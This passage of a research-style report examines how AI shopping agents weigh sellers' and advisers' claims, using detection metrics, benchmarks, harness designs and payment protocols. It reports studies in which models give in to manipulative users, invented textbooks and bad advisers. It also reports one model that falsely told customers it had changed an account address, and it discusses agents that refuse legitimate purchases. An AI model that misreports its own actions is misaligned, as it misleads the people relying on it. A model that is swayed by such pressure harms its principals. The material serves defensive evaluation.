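An agent that refuses every purchase avoids every scam, so avoiding most scams is poor evidence of judgement. In one of Markowitz and Levine's experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted only 14% of the lies but also only 20% of the truths, so its acceptance was weak evidence that a statement was true. Barkett and colleagues found the opposite fault in three other models, which did well on true statements and poorly on deceptive ones.

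Doubting a true claim can also do serious harm. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one AI agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. In the runs where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that voiced doubts about its warnings entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. A test that rewarded scepticism would have given higher scores to the group that fared worse.

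### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, separates good judgement from general suspicion. It starts from two rates. H is the share of true claims that the agent accepts, and F is the share of false claims that it accepts. Two formulas then give the agent's discrimination, d', and its readiness to accept, c:

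d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A higher d' means better discrimination. A negative c means the agent accepts claims easily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to accept them.

Suppose a trusting agent accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, while a wary agent accepts 40% and 10%.

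| | Trusting agent | Wary agent |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 90% | 40% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 60% | 10% |
| False claims avoided | 40% | 90% |
| d' | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 |
| c | −0.77 | +0.77 |

The wary agent rejects more than twice as many false claims as the trusting agent, but it is no better at telling them from true ones. Signal detection theory assumes that each claim gives the agent some impression of truth, and that true claims give a stronger impression on average. The measure d' is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. The agent accepts every claim whose impression is above a cut-off, and c is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the averages. The two agents have the same d' and differ only in c, so raising the trusting agent's cut-off would make it behave like the wary one, even if it learned nothing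 more about batteries or sellers.

By these formulas, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a d' of about 0.2 and a c of about 0.97 in the experiment above. For an agent that refuses everything, z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total number of claims. With this correction, an agent that refuses 100 true claims and 100 false ones has a d' of 0 and a c of about 2.6.

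A higher d' is always better, but the best c depends on the market. For an agent with a given d', the theory puts it at

best c = ln[(share of claims false × loss) / (share of claims true × gain)] / d'

where the loss comes from accepting a false claim and the gain from accepting a true one. For the $400 laptop, where each is $200, the trusting agent has the ideal cut-off if about 69% of claims are true, and the wary agent has it if about 31% are. For the $400 phone that saves $20 if the shop is real, the wary agent's cut-off is ideal if about 90% of the shops are real, and the trusting agent's only if about 98% are. So a suspicious agent may be set correctly for its market, and only its d' shows whether it is also discerning.

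### Users who are right and users who are wrong

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in seven models. Each model answered about 1,860 questions four times each, on subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. For each model, the researchers kept only questions it answered the same way every time, up to 150 answered correctly and up to 150 answered incorrectly. A simulated user then urged the model to change its answer, pushing a wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct one if it had been wrong.

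The user applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases: simply disagreeing, claiming expertise, repeating the answer, or citing a textbook the model couldn't consult. H is the share of conversations in which the model gave in to a user who was right, and F is the share in which it gave in to one who was wrong. The table shows the results for simple disagreement, followed by d' and c when the user cited a textbook.

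| Model | Gave in to wrong user | Gave in to right user | d' | c | d' with textbook | c with textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
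| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | – | – | – | – |

Llama gave in to nearly everyone, so its responses varied too little to estimate d' or c. Across all four kinds of pressure, the GPT-6 models had a d' between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. A test that included only users who were right would have reversed the ranking, with Llama at the top and the two GPT-6 models at the bottom.

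Some of these changes could have come from the model thinking again. To test this, the researchers also had the user ask the model to double-check its answer without proposing another. Models then abandoned between 0% and 21% of their correct answers, and every kind of pressure made every model change more often than that.

Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and they made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real textbooks had an extra clue. DeepSeek gave in to 97% of the users who cited an invented book and 93% of those who cited a real one, a difference that could be due to chance. A laptop seller who names a testing laboratory may have a similar effect on an agent that can't look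 the laboratory up.

More forceful wording had a much smaller effect. It clearly increased concessions only in Ministral 14B, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often when the wording was stronger.

Basta and colleagues also tested what models do rather than what they say. Each model worked in customer support and was allowed to change the email address on an account only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Users without that confirmation pressed for the change anyway. Five models never changed the address in 960 such conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. One of the five was Llama, even though it had given up almost all its correct answers in the other study.

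Of the other two, Ministral 3B made some unverified changes, mostly after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified requests, and in 20% of them it falsely told the customer that it had changed the address.

The support agents had clear rules and a reliable message showing whether the customer qualified, while the models in the question study had nothing comparable. A buying agent may therefore handle a pushy seller well if it can see a trustworthy battery reading, even if it is easily swayed in conversation.

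These d' figures don't carry over directly to shopping. The pressure came from users, whom a model has some reason to defer to, and not from sellers with something to gain. The two sets also held different questions, those the model had answered correctly and those it had got wrong. A model is probably less sure of its wrong answers, so it could give in more often to users who are right even if it doesn't judge what they say.

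### Telling an agent to rely on evidence

Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to treat insistence, repetition and claimed expertise as reasons to re-check an answer, and to change it only if the re-check or a specific argument supported the change. This mostly made the models more reluctant to change their answers, even though the instruction sounds like a fair description of vigilance.

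When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 1% of those who were wrong, down from 7%, but it also gave in to only 32% of those who were right, down from 61%. Its reluctance to agree (c) rose from 0.60 to 1.40, while its ability to tell right users from wrong ones (d') rose only from 1.75 to 1.86, well within the margin of error. Llama gave in to 11% of wrong users, down from 97%, and 38% of right ones, down from 99%. It was the only model that got better at telling them apart, and part of that gain came from no longer agreeing with nearly everyone. Ministral 3B hardly changed.

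In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements, half of them deceptive, using one of seven theories of deception at a time. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. The share of statements judged true ranged much more widely, from 32% with a theory that honest people offer details others could verify to 88% with Levine's own truth-default theory. The theories changed how the models judged statements they were unsure about, but hardly improved their ability to distinguish honest statements from deceptive ones.

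Other evidence suggests that warnings can make agents more discerning. In the group debates of *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one sentence warning that extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task when every agent had read a false passage. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The warning in *ScamWorld* also reduced deception far more than it reduced legitimate purchases.

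These results may be compatible. *ScamWorld*'s agents could recognise nearly all the scams when asked, and the debating agents could presumably use what they already knew about the question. A warning can prompt an agent to use evidence it has been ignoring. If the agent has no evidence about a particular laptop's battery, a warning can only make it accept fewer claims.

### Scoring stated probabilities

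An agent that decides whether to buy or check needs a probability as well as a yes or no. It is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, so that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better.

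Suppose 80 of 100 battery claims are true.

| What the agent states | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 97% for every claim | 0.19 |
| 80% for every claim | 0.16 |
| 95% for 80 claims, of which 76 are true, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are true | 0.07 |

If 80% of claims are true, an agent that says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one claim from another. A tester should therefore compare any Brier score with the score from always stating the base rate, which is 0.16 here. An agent that rates sound claims at 99% and doubtful ones at 96% can tell them apart but is poorly calibrated, so it will skip checks worth making.

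Basta and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence was mostly between 83% and 99%, even on wrong answers. That range was too narrow for the researchers to separate easy questions from hard ones.

### Counting the money

Neither d' nor the Brier score accounts for prices. An agent might judge a hundred cheap cables well and then lose $400 to a fake phone shop, so a test should also record what the principal gained or lost.

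*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, buying stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. The researchers measured the share of each model's spending that went to fraudulent suppliers. They chose not to rank models by how often negotiations with these suppliers ended in a deal, because an agent chooses whom to approach and that measure "rewards never looking".

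Claude Opus 4.7 started with ¥100,000, sent 0.12% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, and finished with an average of ¥259,000. GPT-5.6 Sol sent them 18.48% and finished with ¥1,431,000. Most of these frauds were survivable, since the supplier inflated the price within the normal range or delivered most of the goods. The fraud figures are noisy, though. Each model had only five runs, and for 15 of the 18 models the share varied between runs by more than its average.

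The comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol judged suppliers better, or that being cheated helped it, because profit also depended on what each model stocked and how it set prices. Opus 4.7 ordered from only 4% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, compared with 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it isn't clear that Opus 4.7 recognised the frauds, because the records don't show whether an agent rejected a supplier or just stopped writing to it.

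### Having another model score credulity

Researchers often use an AI model to score long conversations, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did for credulity in their grocery games. Their scale runs from very distrustful to fully trusting, so it is closer to a measure of c than of d'. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the models under test. It was given both sides' real price limits, so it may have scored some replies as credulous because the claim was false, even though the buyer couldn't tell.

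Two judges can also rank agents similarly but disagree about how credulous they are. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) had two models score how shopping agents handled 20 politically sensitive requests, on a scale from 0 (a flat refusal with a lecture) to 1 (an ordinary shopping interaction). The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, but one judge's scores averaged 0.1 lower. A credulity score therefore means little unless the same judge scored everything in the comparison.

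Model judges do better with narrow questions of fact. In *Toolflation* (2026), two model judges decided which of twelve kinds of data each seller claimed its tool would return, and they agreed on 97% to 99% of the sampled decisions. People also find narrow questions easier. Basta and colleagues had three people code samples of the conversations in their study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the coders' agreement was 0.91 on whether the model had given in, but only 0.47 on how it explained itself.

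A tester could therefore ask a judge whether the agent reported the battery as new without attributing the claim to the seller. The tester does not need a judge to tell whether the agent bought the laptop.

### What a good test would contain

A good test is built around matched listings, each shown once with a new battery and once with an old one, at the same price and with the same description. The two versions must still differ in some way, or no agent could tell them apart. Suppose, as before, that 90% of truthful sellers and 20% of untruthful ones can send a convincing photograph of the charge count. An agent that buys only when it gets such a photograph will have a d' of about 2.1. This gives the tester a rough benchmark for good use of the evidence, and shows that an agent with a d' of 1.03 is wasting much of it.

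A test of discernment must not make fraud too easy to spot. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests automated payments, and one of the frauds it includes is a genuine seller charging 15% to 70% more than it quoted. Some honest prices in the test rise by similar amounts, because otherwise a simple price limit would catch every overcharging seller without blocking any honest ones. With the limit set to suit honest trade, their detector flagged only 3% of overcharging, and catching more would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

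Srivastava and Paul also checked whether their test contained unintended clues. A simple program that saw only incidental features, such as session length, couldn't pick out any kind of fraud. They also included one fraud that should have been impossible to detect, in which the seller delivers a cheaper service than the buyer paid for. Their detector flagged it in 4% of cases, compared with 6.5% for honest sessions. A much higher rate would have meant that the test contained such clues. A shopping test could include a false claim about the workshop's wages as the same kind of check.

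The test should also vary base rates and stakes, and give the agent enough information to estimate them. If the share of true battery claims rises from 30% to 80%, an agent with a d' of 1.03 should go from accepting about 38% of the true claims to accepting about 97%, and an agent whose acceptance rate stays the same is following a habit. Markowitz and Levine recall that early chatbots kept a strong bias towards belief even when researchers told them the real share of lies. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims can also make an agent's warnings look more reliable than they are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for false citations, found that language models' warnings were less trustworthy at realistic base rates. Such models were useful mainly where false citations were common or a person reviewed the warnings afterwards.

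The agent should be able to pay for checks, at prices that make only some of them worth buying. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) let models pay to test the reliability of AI collaborators before relying on them. Testing was worth the price in 42 scenarios and not in the other 32. Six models kept buying tests they didn't need, and Claude Sonnet did so in 29 of the 32. Models also skipped tests that were worth the price. Some purchases are too small to justify any outside check. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and human review of one cost 143 times as much.

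For each claim, the tester should record the agent's estimate, whether it checked, whether it bought, and what it told its principal. *Beyond Belief* (2026) does part of this by asking a model whether information is credible and then recording what the model does with it. The agent must have the option of buying nothing. The test also needs to be fairly large. With 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the trusting agent's d' of 1.03 would have a margin of error of about ±0.4, and halving that margin would take about 400 of each.

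The test should include some sellers that the agent's developers have never seen. An agent that has practised against the same sellers may have learned their favourite phrases, or which of them cheat, and would then score well without being able to judge an unfamiliar seller. The tester should therefore withhold whole types of seller and false claim until the test, and use different AI models to play the sellers, since copies of one model may all lie in the same way.

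## Can an agent be trained or built to doubt well?

Developers can make an agent much harder to mislead, but most of the methods researchers have tested also make it less willing to accept good information. The most promising intervention is to make agents refuse offers they can already recognise as bad. If an agent would call a shop fraudulent when asked but buys from it anyway, its developer needs to make it check for fraud before it pays, not teach it more about fraud.

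### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. Both companies give clear rules about a seller's commands but only general guidance about a seller's claims.

Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on the model, and from users. It should treat instructions from any other source as information, including those in web pages or search results and those from another person's AI agent in a negotiation.

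Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about which claims to trust. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It can treat another AI agent with suspicion if that agent proves adversarial. This rule comes close to trusting other agents by default. A seller's agent that politely describes a battery as new has shown no ill intent, so Claude would have no special reason to suspect it, unless the seller's interest in the sale counts as a reason.

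Anthropic also considers too much caution harmful, so an agent that refused to deal with any unfamiliar shop would fall short of its standard.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise gives no authority to instructions in web pages and files. Before using a tool, the model should judge whether the other party is trustworthy. It should also agree with the user on what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget before booking anything. A budget limits how much an agent can lose by believing a false claim, but it doesn't make the agent better at doubting such claims.

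OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August clarification about handling false or unsupported premises, which could help with sellers who take a claim for granted instead of stating it. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models didn't yet fully behave that way.

### Six models and a bad adviser

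In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how easily someone can talk an agent out of a good choice. They built ten shopping tasks from real ads on Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, a classifieds site. In each task, an agent saw the titles, prices and descriptions of four listings for the same item and had to buy one. One listing was the best deal, and another was a real scam that the site later removed.

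In some runs the agent also received messages from an adviser, played by GPT-5. The researchers told the adviser which listing was best and instructed it either to recommend that listing or to steer the agent away from it, in some cases towards the worst one. They told the agent only that the message was a suggestion from an external adviser. The table shows how often each model chose the best deal.

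| Model | No adviser | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 20% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 68% | 22% | 92% |

Bad advice lowered success by 46 percentage points, to slightly below the 25% an agent would get by choosing at random. With only ten tasks, a single purchase can account for a 10-point difference between two models. An agent could also fail without being scammed, by buying a genuine item that was a worse deal.

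The models could usually tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised purchase from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), they gave bad advice an average of −0.48 and good advice 0.65. The researchers conclude that the models trusted the adviser too readily and didn't use the judgement they had. The agents in *ScamWorld* had much the same problem.

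The adviser wasn't the seller, which limits what the result shows about shopping. An agent might be warier of a seller, who has an obvious interest in the sale, than of this adviser, who had no visible reason to lie. But a seller can put the false claim in the listing itself, whereas the bad adviser left the listings unchanged, so the agent could still compare them.

The same models also had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses and choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. Bad advice lowered their success by 50 points on the download task and 26 points on the code task.

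### Keeping advice away from the judgement

A *harness* is software around a model that controls what the model sees and how its answers become actions. Robinson and colleagues built one that stops the adviser's arguments from influencing the agent's own assessment. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads the advice and extracts the recommended choice, such as "buy listing 3".
2. In a separate conversation, without the adviser's message, the model rates the result of that choice from −1 to 1. Call this rating v.
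3. In another separate conversation, the model makes its own choice without seeing the advice or the rating.
4. The harness uses v to update its trust in the adviser, a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5.
5. If the adviser's choice and the model's own choice differ, the harness follows the adviser only if its trust is higher than a fixed weight for the model's own ability. The researchers normally set this weight to the model's estimated success rate without advice.

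For the update, the harness treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the rating if the adviser is helpful, and the remainder as its likelihood if the adviser is malicious. It applies Bayes' rule and then moves part of the way to the result:

new trust = old trust + 0.5 × |v| × (Bayesian result − old trust)

Suppose trust is 0.5 and the model rates the advised purchase at −0.5. The two likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.75, so Bayes' rule gives a trust of 0.25. The harness moves trust a quarter of the way from its old value to this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, and the new trust is 0.4375.

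For a single purchase, the calculation reduces to a cut-off. Trust in the adviser starts at 0.5, and a positive rating v of the adviser's listing raises it to 0.5 + v²/4. If the weight for the model's own ability is 0.7, the harness follows advice that contradicts the model's choice only if v is above about 0.89. The model must therefore rate that listing as nearly ideal after choosing a different one itself.

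One rating can't raise trust above 0.75 or lower it below 0.25. On a single purchase, a weight of 0.8 therefore makes the harness ignore all contrary advice, while a weight of 0.2 makes the harness follow all of it. The shopping results fit this closely. The last column below is the average if good and bad advice are equally common.

| Weight for own ability | Best deal chosen, bad advice | Best deal chosen, good advice | Average |
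|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 93% | 76% |
| Model's estimated success rate | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 70% | 68% |

Robinson and colleagues recommend matching the weight to the model's real ability. That protects the agent well from bad advice, but in these shopping tasks the agent then does only about as well as it would without an adviser. A weight of 0.5 makes the harness follow contrary advice whenever the model rates it above zero, and it gives the better average if more than about 28% of advice is good. A developer should test the 0.5 weight on new tasks before relying on it, because it looks best here only in hindsight. It also did worse on the websites, where the agent had to make a series of choices.

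### What the protection costs

Across all three kinds of task, the harness raised success by 36.4 points when the advice was bad and lowered it by 17.2 points when the advice was good. The researchers also tried a plain warning, which told the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. The warning raised success by 18.1 points under bad advice and lowered it by 15.6 points under good advice.

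Whether either method is worthwhile depends on how often advisers are honest. The table combines the results in different proportions.

| Share of advice that is good | No protection | Warning | Harness | No adviser at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 49% | 67% | 71% |
| 50% | 61% | 62% | 70% | 71% |
| 90% | 85% | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| 100% | 91% | 76% | 74% | 71% |

By these averages, the harness is the best option only if between about 61% and 68% of advice is good. An agent would do better to ignore advisers below that range and to use their advice without the harness above it. These figures count every failure equally, so the harness is worth more in a market where following bad advice loses $400 and missing good advice loses $20.

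The warning's effect varied widely by task and model. In shopping, it raised success under bad advice by 28 points according to the detailed results, although the paper's text gives 25. It made almost no difference to the choice of code. Averaged over all tasks, it raised Qwen's success under bad advice by 35 points and lowered Grok's by about 2.

The warning in *ScamWorld* prevented far fewer legitimate purchases, perhaps partly because it named a particular danger and told the agents to check for it before paying. The warning about advisers didn't tell the agent what to look for. Neither did Basta and colleagues' instruction to rely on evidence, which mostly made the models more reluctant to change their answers.

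The harness uses more computation than the warning, but it leaves a record of its ratings, so a principal can see why the agent followed or ignored a suggestion. How well it protects the agent depends on how accurate those ratings are. When Robinson and colleagues tried it on a puzzle game in which models were worse at recognising bad moves, the plain warning protected them better than the harness did.

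A false battery claim would cause the same difficulty. The model rates the laptop without the adviser's message, but it still reads the seller's claim in the listing that the battery is new. A developer could hide that claim from the model at that step and let it judge from the price, the photographs and the base rate. The harness would then disregard the claim until other evidence supported it.

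Trust also rises without any evidence that the adviser was right. Four suggestions in a row that the model rates at 0.5 raise trust from 0.5 to 0.72, so a dishonest seller could earn trust with harmless recommendations. The simulated agents that judged sources by how well their reports fitted existing beliefs had a similar weakness. When a principal later learns whether a claim was true, the harness should use that outcome instead of the model's rating.

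### Training on good and bad persuasion

A harness leaves the model unchanged, but training could make the model better at deciding when to accept a seller's claim, if the training examples include cases where accepting it is right.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal made an early attempt at this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They had pairs of models discuss questions with known answers, and branched each conversation into a tree of possible replies to see which led towards the right answer and which led away from it. They then trained a model to prefer the better replies, which sometimes meant keeping a correct answer under pressure and sometimes meant giving up a wrong one.

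Models trained only to resist corrections became poor at accepting good ones, and models trained only to accept corrections became poor at resisting bad ones. Training on both gave the best overall results. When a strong model and a weak one worked together without this combined training, their answer depended heavily on which model spoke first, but with it the stronger model more consistently improved the weaker one's answers.

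In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations. Their balanced training raised a small Llama model's accuracy on safety questions from about 4% to 77% when someone tried to persuade it of a wrong answer. It also made the model more receptive to valid corrections.

Neither method trains agents to shop. The answer to a trivia question may already be in a model's training data, in which case the model needs only enough confidence to keep it. But no training data covers whether a stranger's laptop has a new battery. To judge that claim, the model would have to learn what the seller gains from lying, what an honest seller could easily prove, and how strong a photograph is as evidence, so its training examples would need to include that information.

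### Rewards from what turns out to be true

Purchases can supply such examples, because the truth about many claims comes out later. For example, after an agent buys a laptop, the principal can read its charge count, and the developer can reward or penalise the agent's decision. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many decisions and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that earned high rewards.

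The reward should reflect what the principal gained or lost. If an agent earned one point for each right decision and lost one for each wrong decision, it would learn to buy whenever a claim was more likely true than false. That rule works for the laptop but not for the $400 phone that saves $20, which the agent should buy only if it is about 95% sure of the shop. The agent would learn that threshold if it earned $20 for a good phone purchase and lost $400 for a bad one. If the price of each check were also subtracted, it would learn which checks are worth buying.

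A reward for the price alone won't do, since the bargaining models that trained that way learned to bid low without becoming more sceptical.

The mix of examples matters as much as the reward. If every listing in training is a scam, refusing everything earns a perfect score, and training gives the agent no reason to learn anything else. Adding a few honest listings doesn't solve this. If 95% of the training listings are false and $200 is at stake either way, the most profitable cut-off for an agent with a d' of 1.03, like the trusting and wary agents in the earlier example, accepts only about 1% of true claims.

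Even an equal mix can teach an agent the wrong cut-off. The same agent would learn to accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. In the market with 665 true advertisements and 180 false ones, it would gain its principals about $82,000, compared with $97,000 from buying every advertised laptop and about $100,000 from using the right cut-off for that market. Developers can reduce the problem by varying the share of honest sellers during training and giving the agent information it can use to estimate that share.

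Real purchases have another drawback as training data, because they show whether sellers' claims were true only for what the agent bought. An agent that starts out too cautious may therefore never learn that it is.

To correct this, a company can have its agents buy a few doubtful items at random. Suppose they would normally refuse 1,000 laptops but buy 50 of them at random, and 30 turn out to have new batteries. Then about 600 of the 1,000 were probably good, and the agents have been too suspicious. With only 50 purchases, the true share could easily be from 46% to 74%, so the company would want more purchases before changing much. The company should pay for any bad items itself, since its customers didn't choose to take part in the experiment.

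A simulated market avoids this difficulty because the developer knows the truth about every listing, including those the agent refuses. But the simulated sellers have to be realistic. If only the dishonest ones write persuasively, the agent will learn to distrust persuasive writing.

Developers can also reward accurate probabilities with the Brier score. An agent scores best on average when it states the probability it actually holds, so it has a reason not to exaggerate its confidence. This matters when a principal or another program uses that probability to decide whether to pay to have a claim checked.

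Some claims, such as the one about the workshop's wages, will never produce a reward because nobody learns whether they were true. Customer ratings are a poor substitute. In Project Deal, people with the weaker bargaining model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did. An agent trained on customer satisfaction could learn to reassure customers about the wages without any evidence.

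### Asking before buying

An unsure agent can also leave the decision to its principal. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied when an agent should buy automatically, ask first or not buy. They wrote shopping scenarios based on real reviews of clothes and hotels. In the basic scenario, the item suited the shopper, the product information settled the shopper's main concern, and the price and return policy were favourable. Other versions changed one or two of these, for example by removing the information about that concern.

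Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the furthest step they would let the agent take without asking them. Even in the basic scenario, they withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 25,000 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

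When product information was missing or contradictory, the sixteen models in the study bought much more often if their instructions allowed it. They never bought clothes under the most cautious instruction, but bought them about 40% of the time when the user told them to just buy the best match. In 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, the model had itself reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. A price above the user's stated limit did reliably stop the models, which bought in only 0.4% of such cases.

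The researchers then added a check by a separate, cheaper model that read only the shopper's concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the agent had to ask before buying. This prevented every automatic purchase on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 requests for confirmation across all models and scenarios, compared with 657 if the agents had asked before every purchase. Relying on each agent's own report about the evidence would have caught only 60% of the purchases on weak evidence.

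The test favoured the checker because the researchers had created the weak evidence by removing or contradicting the information it looked for. The checker also judged whether the information was sufficient, not whether it was true, so a seller's false claim of a "new battery, fitted in March" could settle a shopper's concern about the battery. A check like this protects buyers much better against omissions than against lies.

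People also disagreed about when an agent should ask before buying. A simple statistical model given 30 to 40 of one person's judgements could predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, with a median accuracy of 79%. But these preferences didn't carry over well from clothes to hotels, so a shopper might have to answer new questions for each kind of purchase. The participants were also playing the role of someone else and weren't spending their own money.

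When the researchers gave the agents a short summary of each person's preferences, purchases that the person hadn't authorised fell by 35 percentage points on average. The agents also asked in 32% of cases, up from 4%, and failed to make 36% of the automatic purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15%.

Each question an agent asks takes the principal's time, and a good offer may disappear before the principal answers. OpenAI warns that asking about trivial actions can train users to approve everything automatically. Approval then protects nobody, although it may make the principal seem responsible for the agent's mistake.

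An agent's questions to its principal are most useful when the principal knows something the agent doesn't, such as how much they mind a bad purchase compared with a missed bargain. The agent can ask once and remember the answer. Asking the principal whether a seller's battery is really new would help much less, because the principal has seen only what the seller wrote.

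## What makes a seller's claim safe to rely on?

A buying agent can safely rely on a claim it can't judge if somebody independent has checked it, or if the seller will have to pay if the claim proves false. Neither requires the agent to be good at spotting lies, but the protection depends on details such as who did the checking and whether the seller will still be in business when a lie is discovered.

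### What each kind of support proves

Suppose the laptop seller wants to back up the claim that the battery is new.

| Support for the claim | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection | The condition of one laptop on one day | The seller ships a different laptop |
| Certificate from a testing body | The workshop, or a sample of its laptops, passed a test | This laptop wasn't in the sample |
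| Digital signature | Who made the claim, and that nobody has altered it since | The claim was false when the seller signed it |
| Escrow | A third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery | The fault appears after the buyer has confirmed |
| Refund promise | The seller has agreed to take the laptop back | The seller refuses or disappears |
| Deposit | The seller loses money if someone proves the claim false | Nobody checks |

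Inspections and certificates give the agent evidence about the battery. Escrow, refunds and deposits mainly change who loses money if the claim is false. (A seller's willingness to offer them is some evidence too, because they cost a liar more than an honest seller.)

If the principal can return the laptop for $15 in postage, a false claim costs $15 instead of $200. The agent then needs to be only 7% sure that the claim about the battery is true before buying, down from 50%. If one seller in five refuses to honour the promise to accept returns, the average loss from a false claim rises to $52, and the agent needs to be about 21% sure.

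A refund promise is another claim by the seller, and a fake shop can make it just as easily, so it doesn't make the $400 phone from an unfamiliar shop safer to buy. Escrow works better. If an escrow company charges $5, the principal saves $15 when the shop is real and loses $5 when it is fake, so the agent needs to be only 25% sure the shop is real, instead of 95%. The escrow company has to be genuine too, so the agent shouldn't let the seller choose it.

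### What a signature proves

Companies building payment systems for agents have put much of their effort into signatures. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

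1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller returns a signed checkout that lists the items and prices.
2. The user approves the purchase on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The approval produces two signed documents, called mandates. One authorises the purchase and goes to the seller, and the other authorises the payment and goes to the payment companies.
4. Both mandates contain a code calculated from the checkout. If anyone changes the checkout, the code no longer matches.

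Under AP2, a user who won't be present for a purchase can sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price. The agent then signs the final purchase, and the seller checks that it falls within those limits. If there is a dispute, the signed records are evidence of what the user and the companies involved saw, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve it.

None of this establishes that the battery is new. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* describes how AP2 works within the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider shopping standard that Google launched in January 2026. In UCP, the seller's signature proves that terms such as the price and the list of items are authentic. The key for checking the signature comes from the seller's own website, so a fake shop could publish a key, sign a checkout for a phone it doesn't have, and pass the check. UCP's designers say that AP2 removes the need for "trust referees"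 between the two sides. That may be true for disputes about what the seller offered, but someone still has to check whether the offer was true.

The seller's signature covers everything in the checkout, including each item's title and any refund terms listed there, but not claims made in a chat. An agent that cares about the battery could therefore ask the seller to add "new battery" to the item's title before signing. An honest seller loses little by agreeing, while a dishonest one would be creating evidence against itself. A refusal wouldn't prove much, since a large shop's software may not allow the change.

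### Who checks the shop?

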